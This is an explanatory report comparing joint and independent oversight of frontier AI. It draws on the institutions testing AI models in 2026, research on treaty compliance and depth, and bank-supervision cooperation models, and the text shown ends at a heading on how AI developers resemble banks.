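# Joint and independent oversight of powerful AI: which works better, and under what conditions

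## What joint and independent oversight of AI are

Oversight of powerful AI means testing, inspecting, regulating and judging the most capable AI models and the companies that build them. An overseer is any institution that does some of this work, such as a government testing institute, regulator, state authority, international body or private testing organisation. A developer is a company that builds frontier models (the most capable models of their time), and it also acts as an overseer when it checks its own models before release.

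Joint oversight of AI, or collaborative governance, means that two or more separate institutions share information, work or decisions. Independent oversight, or independent governance, means that each institution gathers its own evidence and makes its own decisions without seeking the others' agreement.

Neither joint nor independent oversight is better in general. Suppose two institutes each have the staff to run 50 tests of a new model's hacking skills. If they divide the work, they can run 100 different tests between them. If each runs the same 50 independently, they cover half as much ground but may catch a faulty test when their results differ. A government will prefer to divide the work if it is more worried about overlooking a skill than about getting a wrong result. The better choice also depends on other conditions, such as whether the harm from a bad decision crosses borders and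 whether each side can check that the other keeps its promises.

### The overseers in December 2026

The main US testing body is a small center inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has had three names. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (NIST, 2025). The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The new name matches an executive order that directs the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). Much of the center's published work still carries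 the name CAISI. Its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers, testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has, by its own count, over 100 technical staff. It tests models before and after release but has no legal power to make a company hand one over, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it does not want to impose requirements on developers.

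The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers to supervise developers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, which entered into force in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes the Act's requirements on transparency, copyright and safety. A code of practice from 2025 gives developers of the most advanced models guidance on assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. American states also make binding rules. For example, California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements for developers' safety frameworks and for incident reporting.

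Private evaluators include METR, an American nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks unaided, and Apollo Research in Britain. Developers also set conditions for themselves. Twelve of them published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. In these documents, companies promise, for instance, tighter security and closer monitoring if tests show that a model could help novices build biological weapons. Outsiders have so far done little to check whether the companies comply, partly because no standard external audit exists.

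### Degrees of joint work

Between complete separation and complete merger lie several intermediate arrangements.

| Degree | What the overseers share | What each still does alone |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | Nothing | Everything |
| Exchange of information | Methods, results, warnings | Tests, judges and decides |
| Mutual recognition | Finished tests or approvals, which one authority accepts instead of repeating them | Its own part of the testing |
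| Coordinated tests, separate conclusions | A test plan, tools or access | Interprets the results and decides |
| Joint conclusions | The tests and the published finding | Decides what to do about the finding |
| One merged authority | Everything | Nothing |

Overseers rarely work in complete isolation from each other, but American tests of Chinese models come close. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in the summer of 2026. Z.ai had released the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, so anyone could download and test it without help from a Chinese authority.

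The clearest case of information exchange is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their first common guide to testing, completed in 2026, covers the choice of benchmarks, the settings that make two evaluations comparable, and capability elicitation, which means working on a model until it performs as well as it can. The members also published their own papers. Canada's institute wrote about which details evaluators should disclose and which they should withhold, and France's wrote about what to test first when money and time are short. None of this requires members to accept each other's verdicts on a model.

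Mutual recognition does create that kind of obligation. Aviation authorities and medicines regulators already practise it. In AI it would mean, for example, that a developer whose model had passed a British cyber test could skip the equivalent American one. The table places it below coordinated testing because the two authorities need less day-to-day contact, but it requires more trust because the authority that accepts a foreign approval does not repeat the review.

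In a coordinated test, both overseers examine the model. AISI and its American counterpart jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. Whether that was coordinated testing or a joint conclusion depends on how far the two teams reached their findings together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is clearly a joint conclusion, because it presents one set of findings on a Chinese model under both institutes' names.

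The EU AI Office comes closest to a merged authority. Under the AI Act, the Commission, acting through the Office, has sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, instead of each member state supervising them separately. The merger is partial because national authorities keep other duties under the Act, and it includes only EU member states.

Each piece of work has its own place on this scale, so the same two institutions can be at several places at once. CAISI and AISI reached a common finding on Kimi K3, but each published its own assessment of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Whether the American and British institutes "cooperate" is therefore too broad a question to reveal much about the quality of their tests.

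### Independent of whom?

People who call an overseer independent may mean that it is independent of the developer, of other overseers, or of politicians. An overseer can be independent in any one of these ways without being independent in the others.

Independence from the developer means that the company under test does not choose the tester, pay it, or control what it sees. This is scarce in AI, though the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) overstates the problem when it says that AI safety claims rest entirely on companies' own evaluations and on outside assessors the companies select. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. But CAISI's access to unreleased models depends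 on voluntary agreements, so the companies retain some control even when they neither pay the testers nor write the tests. Open-weight models are the exception, because testers can download them without asking.

For the choice between joint and separate work, independence means independence from other overseers. An institution is independent in this sense when it collects its own evidence and reaches its own verdict. CAISI did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST's list of announcements.

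An overseer is independent of political direction when no president, minister or legislator can order, alter or suppress a finding. CAISI looks weak by this standard. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, two unnamed former officials said the center's officials had been getting requests to report informally to a White House office. The center's director lost the job within days of starting in April, the successor resigned after a few months, and nobody has held the post permanently since. The center also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems performed, and in August Congress began to ask why. Critics fear officials might soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget is $10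 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

The episode shows that the center has little independence from the White House, though it doesn't prove that anyone changed a result. NIST still issues the center's draft guidance, including a document on measuring how much AI helps its users, which is open for comment until February 2027. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to write the center into law. A statute would make the center harder to abolish or remodel by order, but it would not stop an official from asking the center to soften a report.

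So CAISI can judge a model without any foreign institute and without a developer's money, and still answer to politicians. A private evaluator may be in the reverse position, with no minister to please but with a developer that decides whether to invite it back. The *International AI Safety Report* is different again. Governments and international organisations nominated its advisory panel, and AISI supplies part of its secretariat, so it is joint work from start to finish. Yet its writers had full discretion over the content. (It is a borderline overseer, since it judges the evidence about AI in general and passes no verdict on particular models.)

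A foreign government can also exercise political direction, as AISI found out in September 2026. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The administration changed its mind in October, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. AISI had its own staff and methods throughout, but it had no right to access the models and could not judge them independently without that access.

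### Joint work with companies, and centralisation

Overseers work with the companies they oversee as well as with one another. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. The developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can measure what the models can do without those restrictions. Outsiders could not measure this on a closed model without the company's help. But such an agreement is between an examiner and the company it examines, so it doesn't add a second examiner. It also carries a different danger, that the examiner becomes too fond of the company or too dependent on it.

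A company can also help to build the test. The first product of CAISI's partnership with Scale AI, a firm that builds testing infrastructure, is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government picked the subject, and Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that analysis and policy decisions should stay with the government. He also said that governments need their own tests because developers' models learn the tests that circulate widely, which makes their scores less meaningful. Sharing tests among overseers carries a similar risk, because a secret test is harder to keep secret when more institutes have copies.

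*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, uses "co-governance" in yet another sense, to mean giving ordinary people part of the power to make AI policy, for example through citizens' assemblies. This is a proposal about democracy, and it could be adopted with any number of regulators.

Centralisation concerns how many bodies hold authority, and joint work does not change that number. The ten members of the testing network remained separate bodies after they agreed on a guide, and each may depart from it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of how AI risks could turn into catastrophe, says that countries can coordinate without identical regulation, as long as they attend to the gaps that cross-border development and use create. A government can also centralise at home while cooperating less abroad. In the autumn of 2026 the White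 House set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, within weeks of its attempt to put British testers at the back of the queue.

### Which comparisons the question covers

Bengio and colleagues give reasons for and against international coordination without recommending a policy. Policymakers know little about how developers test their models, and poor information sharing among the companies involved makes it hard to tell which risks are most likely. Overseers can fill some of those gaps by pooling what they know. But governments also face what the Report calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for proof, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Coordination brings a sound safeguard to more countries, but it also makes a poor one harder to drop, because each country must then persuade the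 rest. Bengio and colleagues judge it too early to say in detail how the new laws in Europe, South Korea and California affect actual risks, so the record of those laws cannot yet settle whether countries should coordinate.

Several pairs of institutions face a choice between joint and independent oversight: two national institutes, a federal government and its states, a public institute and a private evaluator, or two competing developers that might set safety rules together. The useful comparison is between the same overseers, with the same money and legal powers, working together to different degrees. Comparing a joint test with no test would show only that testing is worthwhile. Whether governments should regulate AI is a separate question.

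Overseers can also vary how closely they work together from one part of their work to another. For example, two institutes could agree on which dangers to look for and share their software, then test the model separately and write down their verdicts before either sees the other's.

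## What "more effective" means and how to compare two arrangements

Whether two institutes should test a model together, separately or in some mixture depends on what their governments want. The governments want to catch dangerous models with few false alarms, which hold up safe and useful ones. Speed matters because a warning is less useful after a release, and may be of very little use if the model is open-weight, since nobody can recall the copies. Cost includes both developers' and testers' staff time. Compliance means that developers and governments do what they agreed to do. An arrangement survives political change if it still works after an election or a change of minister. It is legitimate if the people it affects accept that the right institution decided fairly, even when they dislike the decision.

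An arrangement can win on some of these criteria and lose on others. Suppose two institutes face 100 new models over several years, and 10 of the models have a dangerous skill. The institutes can form one team that gives one verdict on each model. Or each can test every model alone, and a warning from either one holds up the release. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Criterion | One joint test | Two separate tests |
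|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught, out of 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Safe models held up, out of 90 | 4 | 11 |
| Time to a verdict | 4 weeks, because the team must agree | 3 weeks |
| Staff-weeks per model | 6 | 10 |
| Compliance | Developers get one set of requests | Developers get two, which may conflict |
| If one government pulls out | Testing stops until the other rebuilds its team | The other institute carries on |
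| Legitimacy | Both governments stand behind the verdict | Each public can rely on its own institute, but the verdicts may clash |

The separate tests miss one fewer dangerous model and delay seven more safe ones. Judged on errors alone, they are better only if missing one dangerous model does more harm than delaying seven safe ones, and a single score for "effectiveness" would hide that judgment. Most people would accept the seven delays to catch a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but they might not accept them to catch one that writes slightly more convincing scam emails.

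### Rules, behaviour and harm

An overseer's output is what it produces, such as rules, tests and reports. Behaviour is what developers then do, such as repairing a safeguard or postponing a release. The outcome is the harm this prevents. The international testing network's common guide is an output. It affects behaviour only if evaluators or developers work differently because of it, and it affects outcomes only if, say, fewer cyberattacks succeed as a result.

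Researchers who study environmental treaties have long disagreed about how to measure effectiveness. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of twenty years of research, reports that some call an agreement effective if it solves the problem that led states to make it, while others assess outputs, outcomes and impacts separately. Outputs are the easiest of the three to count but the least closely related to the results people care about.

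Following the rules doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, give the example of the International Whaling Convention, whose members kept fully to the quotas its commission set. The whale population crashed anyway because the quotas were too high. Something similar could happen with AI if every developer honestly ran an agreed test that missed a dangerous skill.

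### Compared with what?

Joint work makes a difference only if it leads to something that would not have happened otherwise. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, defines the effectiveness of international law similarly, as the change in a state's behaviour compared with what it would have done without the law. A state complies, by contrast, whenever its conduct meets the legal standard, whatever the reason.

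Comparing the years before and after an agreement can mislead. Imagine that developers repair 50 percent of the serious flaws that two separate institutes report to them. The institutes merge their testing, and three years later developers repair 80 percent. If public pressure would have raised the figure to 75 percent anyway, the merger added only 5 of the 30 points. Nobody can observe that 75 percent, so researchers have to estimate it, perhaps from the earlier trend or from similar institutes that did not merge.

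Governments can exploit this difficulty when they choose a baseline. The Kyoto Protocol measured emissions cuts against 1990 levels. By the time Russia ratified it, the collapse of the Soviet economy had already greatly reduced Russia's emissions, so it could meet its target without doing much. Meyer also recalls that American negotiators on acid rain wanted a standard based on the best available technology, which the United States had already largely installed. An AI developer could do the same by signing a pledge to run the tests it already runs.

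### Depth of cooperation and the selection problem

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, turned this worry into a general criticism of research on treaties. They were answering what they call the managerial school, which includes Chayes and Chayes. These scholars had found that states mostly keep their agreements, even with little threat of punishment, and concluded that governments should treat breaches as problems to manage through clearer rules, technical help and openness.

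Downs and colleagues compare that reasoning to the mistake of an imaginary school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. She counts the wrong notes, finds equally few in both, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose what they agree to, and they seldom spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break. Because of this selection problem, a high rate of compliance may show only that they promised what they would have done anyway.

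To deal with this problem, a researcher needs to know how much the agreement demanded. Downs and colleagues call this the depth of cooperation. In theory, depth is the share of the possible joint benefits that an agreement captures. Since nobody knows what a perfect agreement would achieve, they instead measure how far the agreement requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. For a pollution treaty, that is the level of pollution expected without the treaty minus the level the treaty allows. They suggest estimating the expected level from the situation at signing or from the trend before it, and admit that both estimates are crude.

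Ranking agreements by how much they change behavior can reverse a ranking based on compliance. Suppose developers would spend four weeks testing each new model for dangerous skills if no agreement existed. A shallow agreement requires five weeks and everyone complies, so it adds one week. A deep agreement requires twelve weeks, but only half the developers comply and the rest still spend four. The average is then eight weeks, so the deep agreement adds four times as much testing as the shallow one. Meyer makes the same point about human rights treaties, which may improve states' conduct over time even though states often breach them.

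Deeper agreements also make cheating more tempting. In a model Downs and colleagues use, two states start with tariffs of 100 percent and can agree to lower them. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. A 5 percent cut is stable if each state would respond to cheating by suspending cooperation for two periods. Even the threat of suspending it forever supports a cut of only about 37 percent. States that cannot threaten severe punishment will therefore sign shallow agreements and comply with them.

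Much of the history of arms control fits this account. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, of 1972, froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers at the existing level and let the Soviet Union finish those it was building. The second allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. The later START agreement, however, cut warheads by about 40 percent with no provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was falling apart at the time, so the old rate of arms production is a poor guide to what would have happened without the agreement. That is reasonable, but it shows how much their argument depends on a number that nobody can observe. A critic can call almost any successful agreement shallow by assuming that the states would have changed course anyway.

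### The case for starting shallow

Chayes and Chayes published most of the managerial school's answer three years before this criticism appeared. They think nobody can measure the general level of compliance. They defend the belief that states tend to comply as a useful working assumption, and never claimed to have proved that states comply because of treaties. They accept that states avoid strict rules when they doubt that others will keep them, but argue that a loose agreement may be the start of more serious work, because states discover and revise their interests while they negotiate.

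Their best example is the ozone layer. A 1985 convention obliged its members to do little more than cooperate on research and exchange information. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol required them to halve their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, which were destroying the ozone layer, by 2000. In 1990 they agreed to stop using these gases altogether by the same date. Someone assessing the agreement in 1985 would have found that it had almost no depth.

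Downs and colleagues interpret the same history differently. They say most of the cuts came before states ratified the Protocol, and they cite economists who concluded that it recorded reductions polluters were already willing to make. The disagreement is over whether the shallow convention led to the deeper commitments or whether both resulted from better science and cheaper substitutes. The ozone case alone cannot settle this, because we cannot observe what would have happened without the 1985 convention.

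Chayes and Chayes also object to treating every breach as cheating. Four years after the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption, and most of those that hadn't were developing countries without the staff or expertise to report it. For such members, help is more useful than punishment. A treaty can also work despite some breaches, just as a speed limit can work even though American police tolerate drivers who go ten miles an hour over it.

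This works less well for rules that are expensive to follow. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but tankers exceeded the limits many times over. New rules in 1978 required separate ballast tanks, which were expensive and reduced cargo space, yet compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school counts this as a success for openness, since an inspector can see whether a ship has the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Openness and the threat of detention probably both mattered. Downs and colleagues chose such cases as counterexamples, so the cases don't show how often enforcement is necessary.

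An agreement can change how states behave even when there is evidence of selection. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can attract states that were already inclined to comply and then hold them to it when they are tempted to stop. Statistical corrections can sometimes separate selection from the agreement's own effect, and researchers have used them on agreements between bank supervisors.

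### What 224 studies of treaties found

Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues made the broadest attempt to measure what treaties achieve, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the team went through 24,096 records over ten years and found 224 quantitative evaluations. Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine their results statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

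In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. They found no measurable benefit from treaties in the other five areas: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security. For these five, they compared four design features. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference, but enforcement measures, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, did. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also tended to do better.

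These results give some support to Downs and colleagues, who expected enforcement to matter and suspected that large groups would settle for shallow agreements. But they had used trade as a leading example of depth and enforcement growing together, and according to Poirier, trade treaties worked with or without enforcement. Effects were larger when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force, which gives some support to the managerial school. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may change what governments do. Selection could also produce this pattern, if governments sign when they have already begun to change.

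The method is seriously limited because nobody can assign treaties to countries at random. Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues therefore expected to find no randomised trials when they published their plan for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (2016). Countries choose which treaties to join, so selection can distort the results in either direction. For example, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit. If so, signatories would have worse outcomes even if the convention harmed no one.

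The review also combined very different outcomes by converting them into Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, so it shows how clearly an effect differs from zero better than it shows the effect's size. A missing effect may also reflect a lack of research, since Poirier and Hoffman write that many of the treaties either failed or "have been insufficiently studied". Their finding is a good reason to doubt that a treaty will work just because many countries have signed it, but it is weak evidence that security treaties in general do nothing.

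It applies only loosely to AI testing, because the review left out agreements between just two countries, such as one between Britain and the United States, and most joint testing of AI rests on voluntary arrangements rather than treaties. The depth of an agreement is a better guide. When institutes agree on common settings for a test, each gains from matching the others, so they need little enforcement. An agreement to delay a profitable model would be much deeper, and governments' good record of keeping easier agreements is weak evidence that they would keep this one.

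### Rare disasters and young institutions

Avoiding a catastrophe is the outcome that matters most in AI, but it is almost useless for comparing two arrangements over a few years. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent a year under separate oversight and 1 percent under joint oversight. Three years would pass without a catastrophe 94 percent of the time under separate oversight and 97 percent of the time under joint oversight, so three safe years would be almost no evidence of which was better. Ten safe years would still be weak evidence, since the figures would be 82 and 90 percent.

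Researchers therefore have to rely on behaviour and on smaller, more frequent results, such as flaws found before release, warnings that later proved wrong, and repairs a developer made because of a report. These measures are useful only if they correlate with the risk of catastrophe. An institute may find many minor flaws and still miss one that could lead to a catastrophe.

The selection problem affects the record of AI testing too. If the American and British institutes' joint report on Kimi K3 was better than their separate reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, that might be because they chose to collaborate on the model that both found most important or easiest to test. They could avoid this problem by drawing lots to decide which models to test together. They could also ask a third party to plant known flaws in some test models and count how many each arrangement found. If one arrangement found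 16 of 20 planted flaws and the other found 11, the result would be informative within months, at least about the kinds of flaws that were planted.

Such trials would measure errors, speed and cost, but they couldn't show whether an arrangement survives political change. We can see that only when a government changes its mind, as the White House did about British testing in September 2026.

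## Spillovers and differences between jurisdictions

An agreement can change what developers do and still be a mistake, because a rule that suits one country may suit its partner badly. Economists have a standard argument about when a common rule is still worth having. Because an overseer answers to its own public, it counts the harm a bad decision does at home and tends to ignore the harm abroad, so separate overseers are too lenient when much of the harm crosses the border. A joint overseer counts the harm to everyone, but it usually applies one rule everywhere, and that rule will fit some places badly if they differ in their risks, values or institutions. Joint oversight therefore works better than separate oversight only when spillovers outweigh these differences.

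The economist Wallace Oates made this argument about central and local government in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). *Supranational Supervision* (Beck and Wagner 2016) applied it to banks. In its model, a supervisor learns how likely a shaky bank is to recover and must either close it, which saves the money invested in it, or let it continue. If the bank then fails, borrowers and other banks suffer too, some of them abroad. Suppose each unit of money returns 1.1 if the bank recovers, and a failure loses the unit and does another 0.3 of damage. A supervisor who counts all the damage closes any bank whose chance of recovery is below 92.9 percent. A national supervisor who ignores the half that falls on foreigners closes it only below 92 percent, and so exposes foreigners to losses from banks that the first supervisor would have closed.

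Supervisors seem to behave this way in practice. A study described in Beck (2025), an overview of research on bank supervision, examined how weak banks had become by the time supervisors intervened. Supervisors intervened later when more of a bank's deposits and assets were abroad, and earlier when foreigners owned more of its shares. This fits the theory, since shareholders gain most if a weak bank gambles and wins, while depositors and borrowers suffer if it loses.

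### Two countries and one rule

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose two countries, A and B, each decide how strictly to test AI models, where strictness, s, is the number of weeks of testing required before release. Each country gains b for every week of its own testing and e for every week of the other's, because the other country's testing stops some dangerous models that would have done harm across the border. Testing for s weeks costs a country s²/2, so each extra week costs more than the one before.

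A country acting alone adds weeks of testing until the next week costs as much as it brings in at home, which happens at s = b. The two countries would do best together if each also counted the benefit of its testing to the other and chose s = b + e. A country that misses this level reduces their combined net benefit by half the square of the gap. Acting alone, each country falls short by e, so the total loss is e²/2 + e²/2 = e².

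A joint overseer with one rule for both countries counts the spillovers in full. Its best choice is the average of the two values of b, plus e. If each country's b differs from the average by d, the rule is too lenient for one country and too strict for the other, each by d, and the total loss is d squared. Joint oversight therefore works better than independent oversight exactly when e is greater than d.

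Let b be 6 in country A, which has more to fear from dangerous models, and 2 in country B. The average is 4 and d is 2. The table gives each country's benefits minus its costs, first with a small spillover and then with a large one.

| Spillover (e) | Arrangement | Strictness in A and B | Net benefit to A | Net benefit to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each alone | 6 and 2 | 20 | 8 | 28 |
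| 1 | One joint rule | 5 and 5 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 1 | Joint agreement on different rules | 7 and 3 | 20.5 | 8.5 | 29 |
| 3 | Each alone | 6 and 2 | 24 | 20 | 44 |
| 3 | One joint rule | 7 and 7 | 38.5 | 10.5 | 49 |
| 3 | Joint agreement on different rules | 9 and 5 | 28.5 | 24.5 | 53 |

With the small spillover, the countries lose 1 by acting alone and 4 by sharing a rule, so they do better acting alone. With the large spillover, they lose 9 by acting alone and still lose 4 by sharing a rule, so they do better sharing one.

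Yet country B would refuse the joint rule even when the spillover is large, because its own net benefit would fall from 20 to 10.5. Country A would gain 14.5, so it could pay B 12, for example, and both would be better off. Without such a payment, a rule that benefits the two countries together may never come into force. Beck and Wagner find the same problem in their model, where a common supervisor can raise total welfare and still leave one country worse off. When the spillover is small, the country where bank failures do less damage loses, because the common rule is too strict for it. When the spillover is large, that country gains so much from tighter supervision of its neighbour's banks that the neighbour may lose instead.

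A small country can also benefit from a common rule even if the rule mostly reflects a large neighbour's needs. Most banks are foreign to it, so most of the danger comes from decisions it does not control.

### Agreements that allow different rules

A joint rule loses d squared only because it is the same for both countries. The loss disappears if they instead agree that each will go further than it would alone, by e. With the large spillover, A tests for 9 weeks and B for 5, and each is 4.5 better off than on its own, without either paying the other. In this model, such an agreement always beats both separate oversight and a joint rule, so the case for separate oversight depends on whether governments can reach one.

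Beck and Wagner give several reasons why joint oversight mostly doesn't treat countries differently. A European supervisor that closed banks in the south but let equally weak ones in the north stay open would face an outcry, even if it had good reasons. National supervisors also know more about local conditions than a common one does, and governments may have to sign an agreement before anyone knows which of them will face the higher costs. International bank rules set the same capital requirements for all the countries they cover, even though a bank failure must cost some of them more than others. An AI agreement that made one country's developers wait nine weeks and another's only five would draw the same complaint about fairness, probably from the developers first.

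Governments also have a reason to misstate their needs. A single rule is cruder than separate quotas, but it gives them less to misstate. Suppose the large-spillover agreement sets each country's testing by what that country reports, and A claims that its b is 3 instead of 6. A's quota falls from 9 weeks to 6, and its net benefit rises from 28.5 to 33, while B's net benefit falls from 24.5 to 15.5. The total is then 48.5, slightly less than under the single rule. If B also understates its b by 3, A tests for 6 weeks and B for 2, the same as without an agreement.

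A minimum standard, which every country must meet and any country may exceed, is a compromise between separate supervision and a uniform rule. Beck and Wagner show that, in their model, a well-chosen minimum always does better in total than separate supervision and never does worse than a uniform rule. In the example with the small spillover, a minimum of 3 weeks would leave A at 6 and raise B from 2, for a total of 28.5, compared with 28 under separate supervision and 25 under a uniform rule. With the large spillover, the best minimum is 7 weeks, the same as the uniform rule. Consent remains a problem, because B would still be half a point worse off in the first case. The case for a minimum also assumes that a country's extra strictness never hurts its neighbours.

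### What happened when bank supervisors cooperated

Bank supervisors have signed enough agreements with one another for researchers to test the theory. *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2022) uses hand-collected data on these agreements for 93 countries, or 4,278 possible pairs. By 2013, about 12 percent of the pairs had an agreement. Some pairs had only promised to share information and allow inspections, while a few had a common supervisor.

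In the working-paper version, Beck and colleagues follow 197 parent banks from 1995 to 2013. For each year, they measure cooperation as the share of a bank's foreign subsidiaries, weighted by assets, whose supervisors have an agreement with the bank's home supervisor. This share averages 0.6.

They measure stability mainly by the Z-score, which is the sum of a bank's return on assets and its capital as a share of assets, divided by the typical fluctuation in that return. A bank with a 1 percent return, 9 percent capital and a typical fluctuation of 2 percentage points scores 5, so its return would have to drop by five times the typical fluctuation to wipe out its capital.

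When a bank's index was one standard deviation higher (0.445, or nearly half its foreign assets), its Z-score was 24 percent higher. This estimate compares each bank with its own average over the years and adjusts for changes that affected all banks at once, so the result can't be explained simply by cooperating countries having sounder banks.

The effect came entirely from the smaller half of the banks, where it was 53 percent. Even among these, only banks with a large share of their assets abroad showed it. Their profits became steadier, but they held no more capital. Beck and colleagues think this is because foreign supervisors find it hard to see how risky a bank's loans are, so shared information helps, whereas international rules already cover capital. They suggest that the large banks showed no effect because they are complex and because supervisors may treat some of them as too big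 to fail.

Governments choose their partners, so the selection problem applies here too. Supervisors might, for instance, sign agreements because their banks are in trouble. To address this, Beck and colleagues used how similarly two governments vote in the UN General Assembly. Governments that vote alike are more likely to sign a supervision agreement, and banks are unlikely to influence how diplomats vote. They used the votes to predict each pair's chance of cooperating, then combined the predictions with where each bank had its subsidiaries at the start of the period. The smaller banks still looked more stable when there was more cooperation, but the p-value was 5.2 percent, just above the usual 5 percent threshold. The method would mislead if friendly governments also steady each other's banks in other ways, such as emergency loans. Beck and colleagues say they cannot prove causation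 conclusively.

An agreement to share information does little good if neither side has good information. Cooperation between bank supervisors worked better where supervision was stricter, and its link with stability was more than twice as strong where banks had to have outside audits.

Beck and colleagues then examined which countries cooperate. They built an index of spillovers, based on factors such as cross-border banking and a shared currency, and an index of differences, based on factors such as language, distance and voting at the UN. A one-standard-deviation increase in spillovers raised the chance of an agreement by 9 percentage points, and the same increase in differences lowered it by 6. Both effects are large relative to the average chance of 12 percent. They conclude that cooperation is not always desirable, even though it makes banks safer, because for some pairs of countries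 the drawbacks may outweigh the gains. The pattern fits the theory, but it shows only that governments act as if they weighed spillovers against differences. Some pairs may have no agreement simply because nobody had time to negotiate one.

Fully merging supervision may influence banks that looser agreements do not. Since 2014 the European Central Bank has supervised the euro area's large banks directly. Beck cites research showing that banks expecting to come under its supervision cut lending and raised capital ratios, compared with banks too small to qualify. This suggests that large banks respond to a common supervisor with real powers, though it doesn't show that fewer of them fail.

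### Risk that moves to a third country

When two countries supervise a bank together, the bank may shift its risk-taking to a third country. Wagner (2023) suggested this as a possible reason why cooperation had no effect on the largest banks, which have the most countries to shift risk to.

The evidence for such shifting is fairly strong. *Cooperation externalities* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2022) found that banking groups moved lending and risk into subsidiaries in third countries when agreements covered their operations elsewhere. It estimated that this raised a country's share of foreign loans by 16 percent. The published version, *Supervisory cooperation and regulatory arbitrage* (2025), draws on 268 agreements and estimates the average distortion in a country's foreign lending at 21 percent. According to Beck, the subsidiaries that received the extra lending also borrowed more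 heavily and came closer to default.

So two cooperating countries can impose the same kind of spillovers on a third that a lone country imposes on its neighbour. The 2022 version estimates that governments are 26 percentage points more likely to cooperate because they ignore these spillovers when deciding. It proposes "cooperating on cooperation" as the remedy. Less ambitious measures also help. Banks shifted less risk into countries that had strict supervision of their own or had joined the cooperation.

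Country C can also benefit. In later work that Beck describes, firms there got better loan terms, and the extra money went mostly to sound firms, which invested more and earned higher profits. This weakens the case against partial agreements in banking, but it offers little reassurance about AI if what moves to Country C is a model that could help someone make a virus.

### How far AI developers resemble banks

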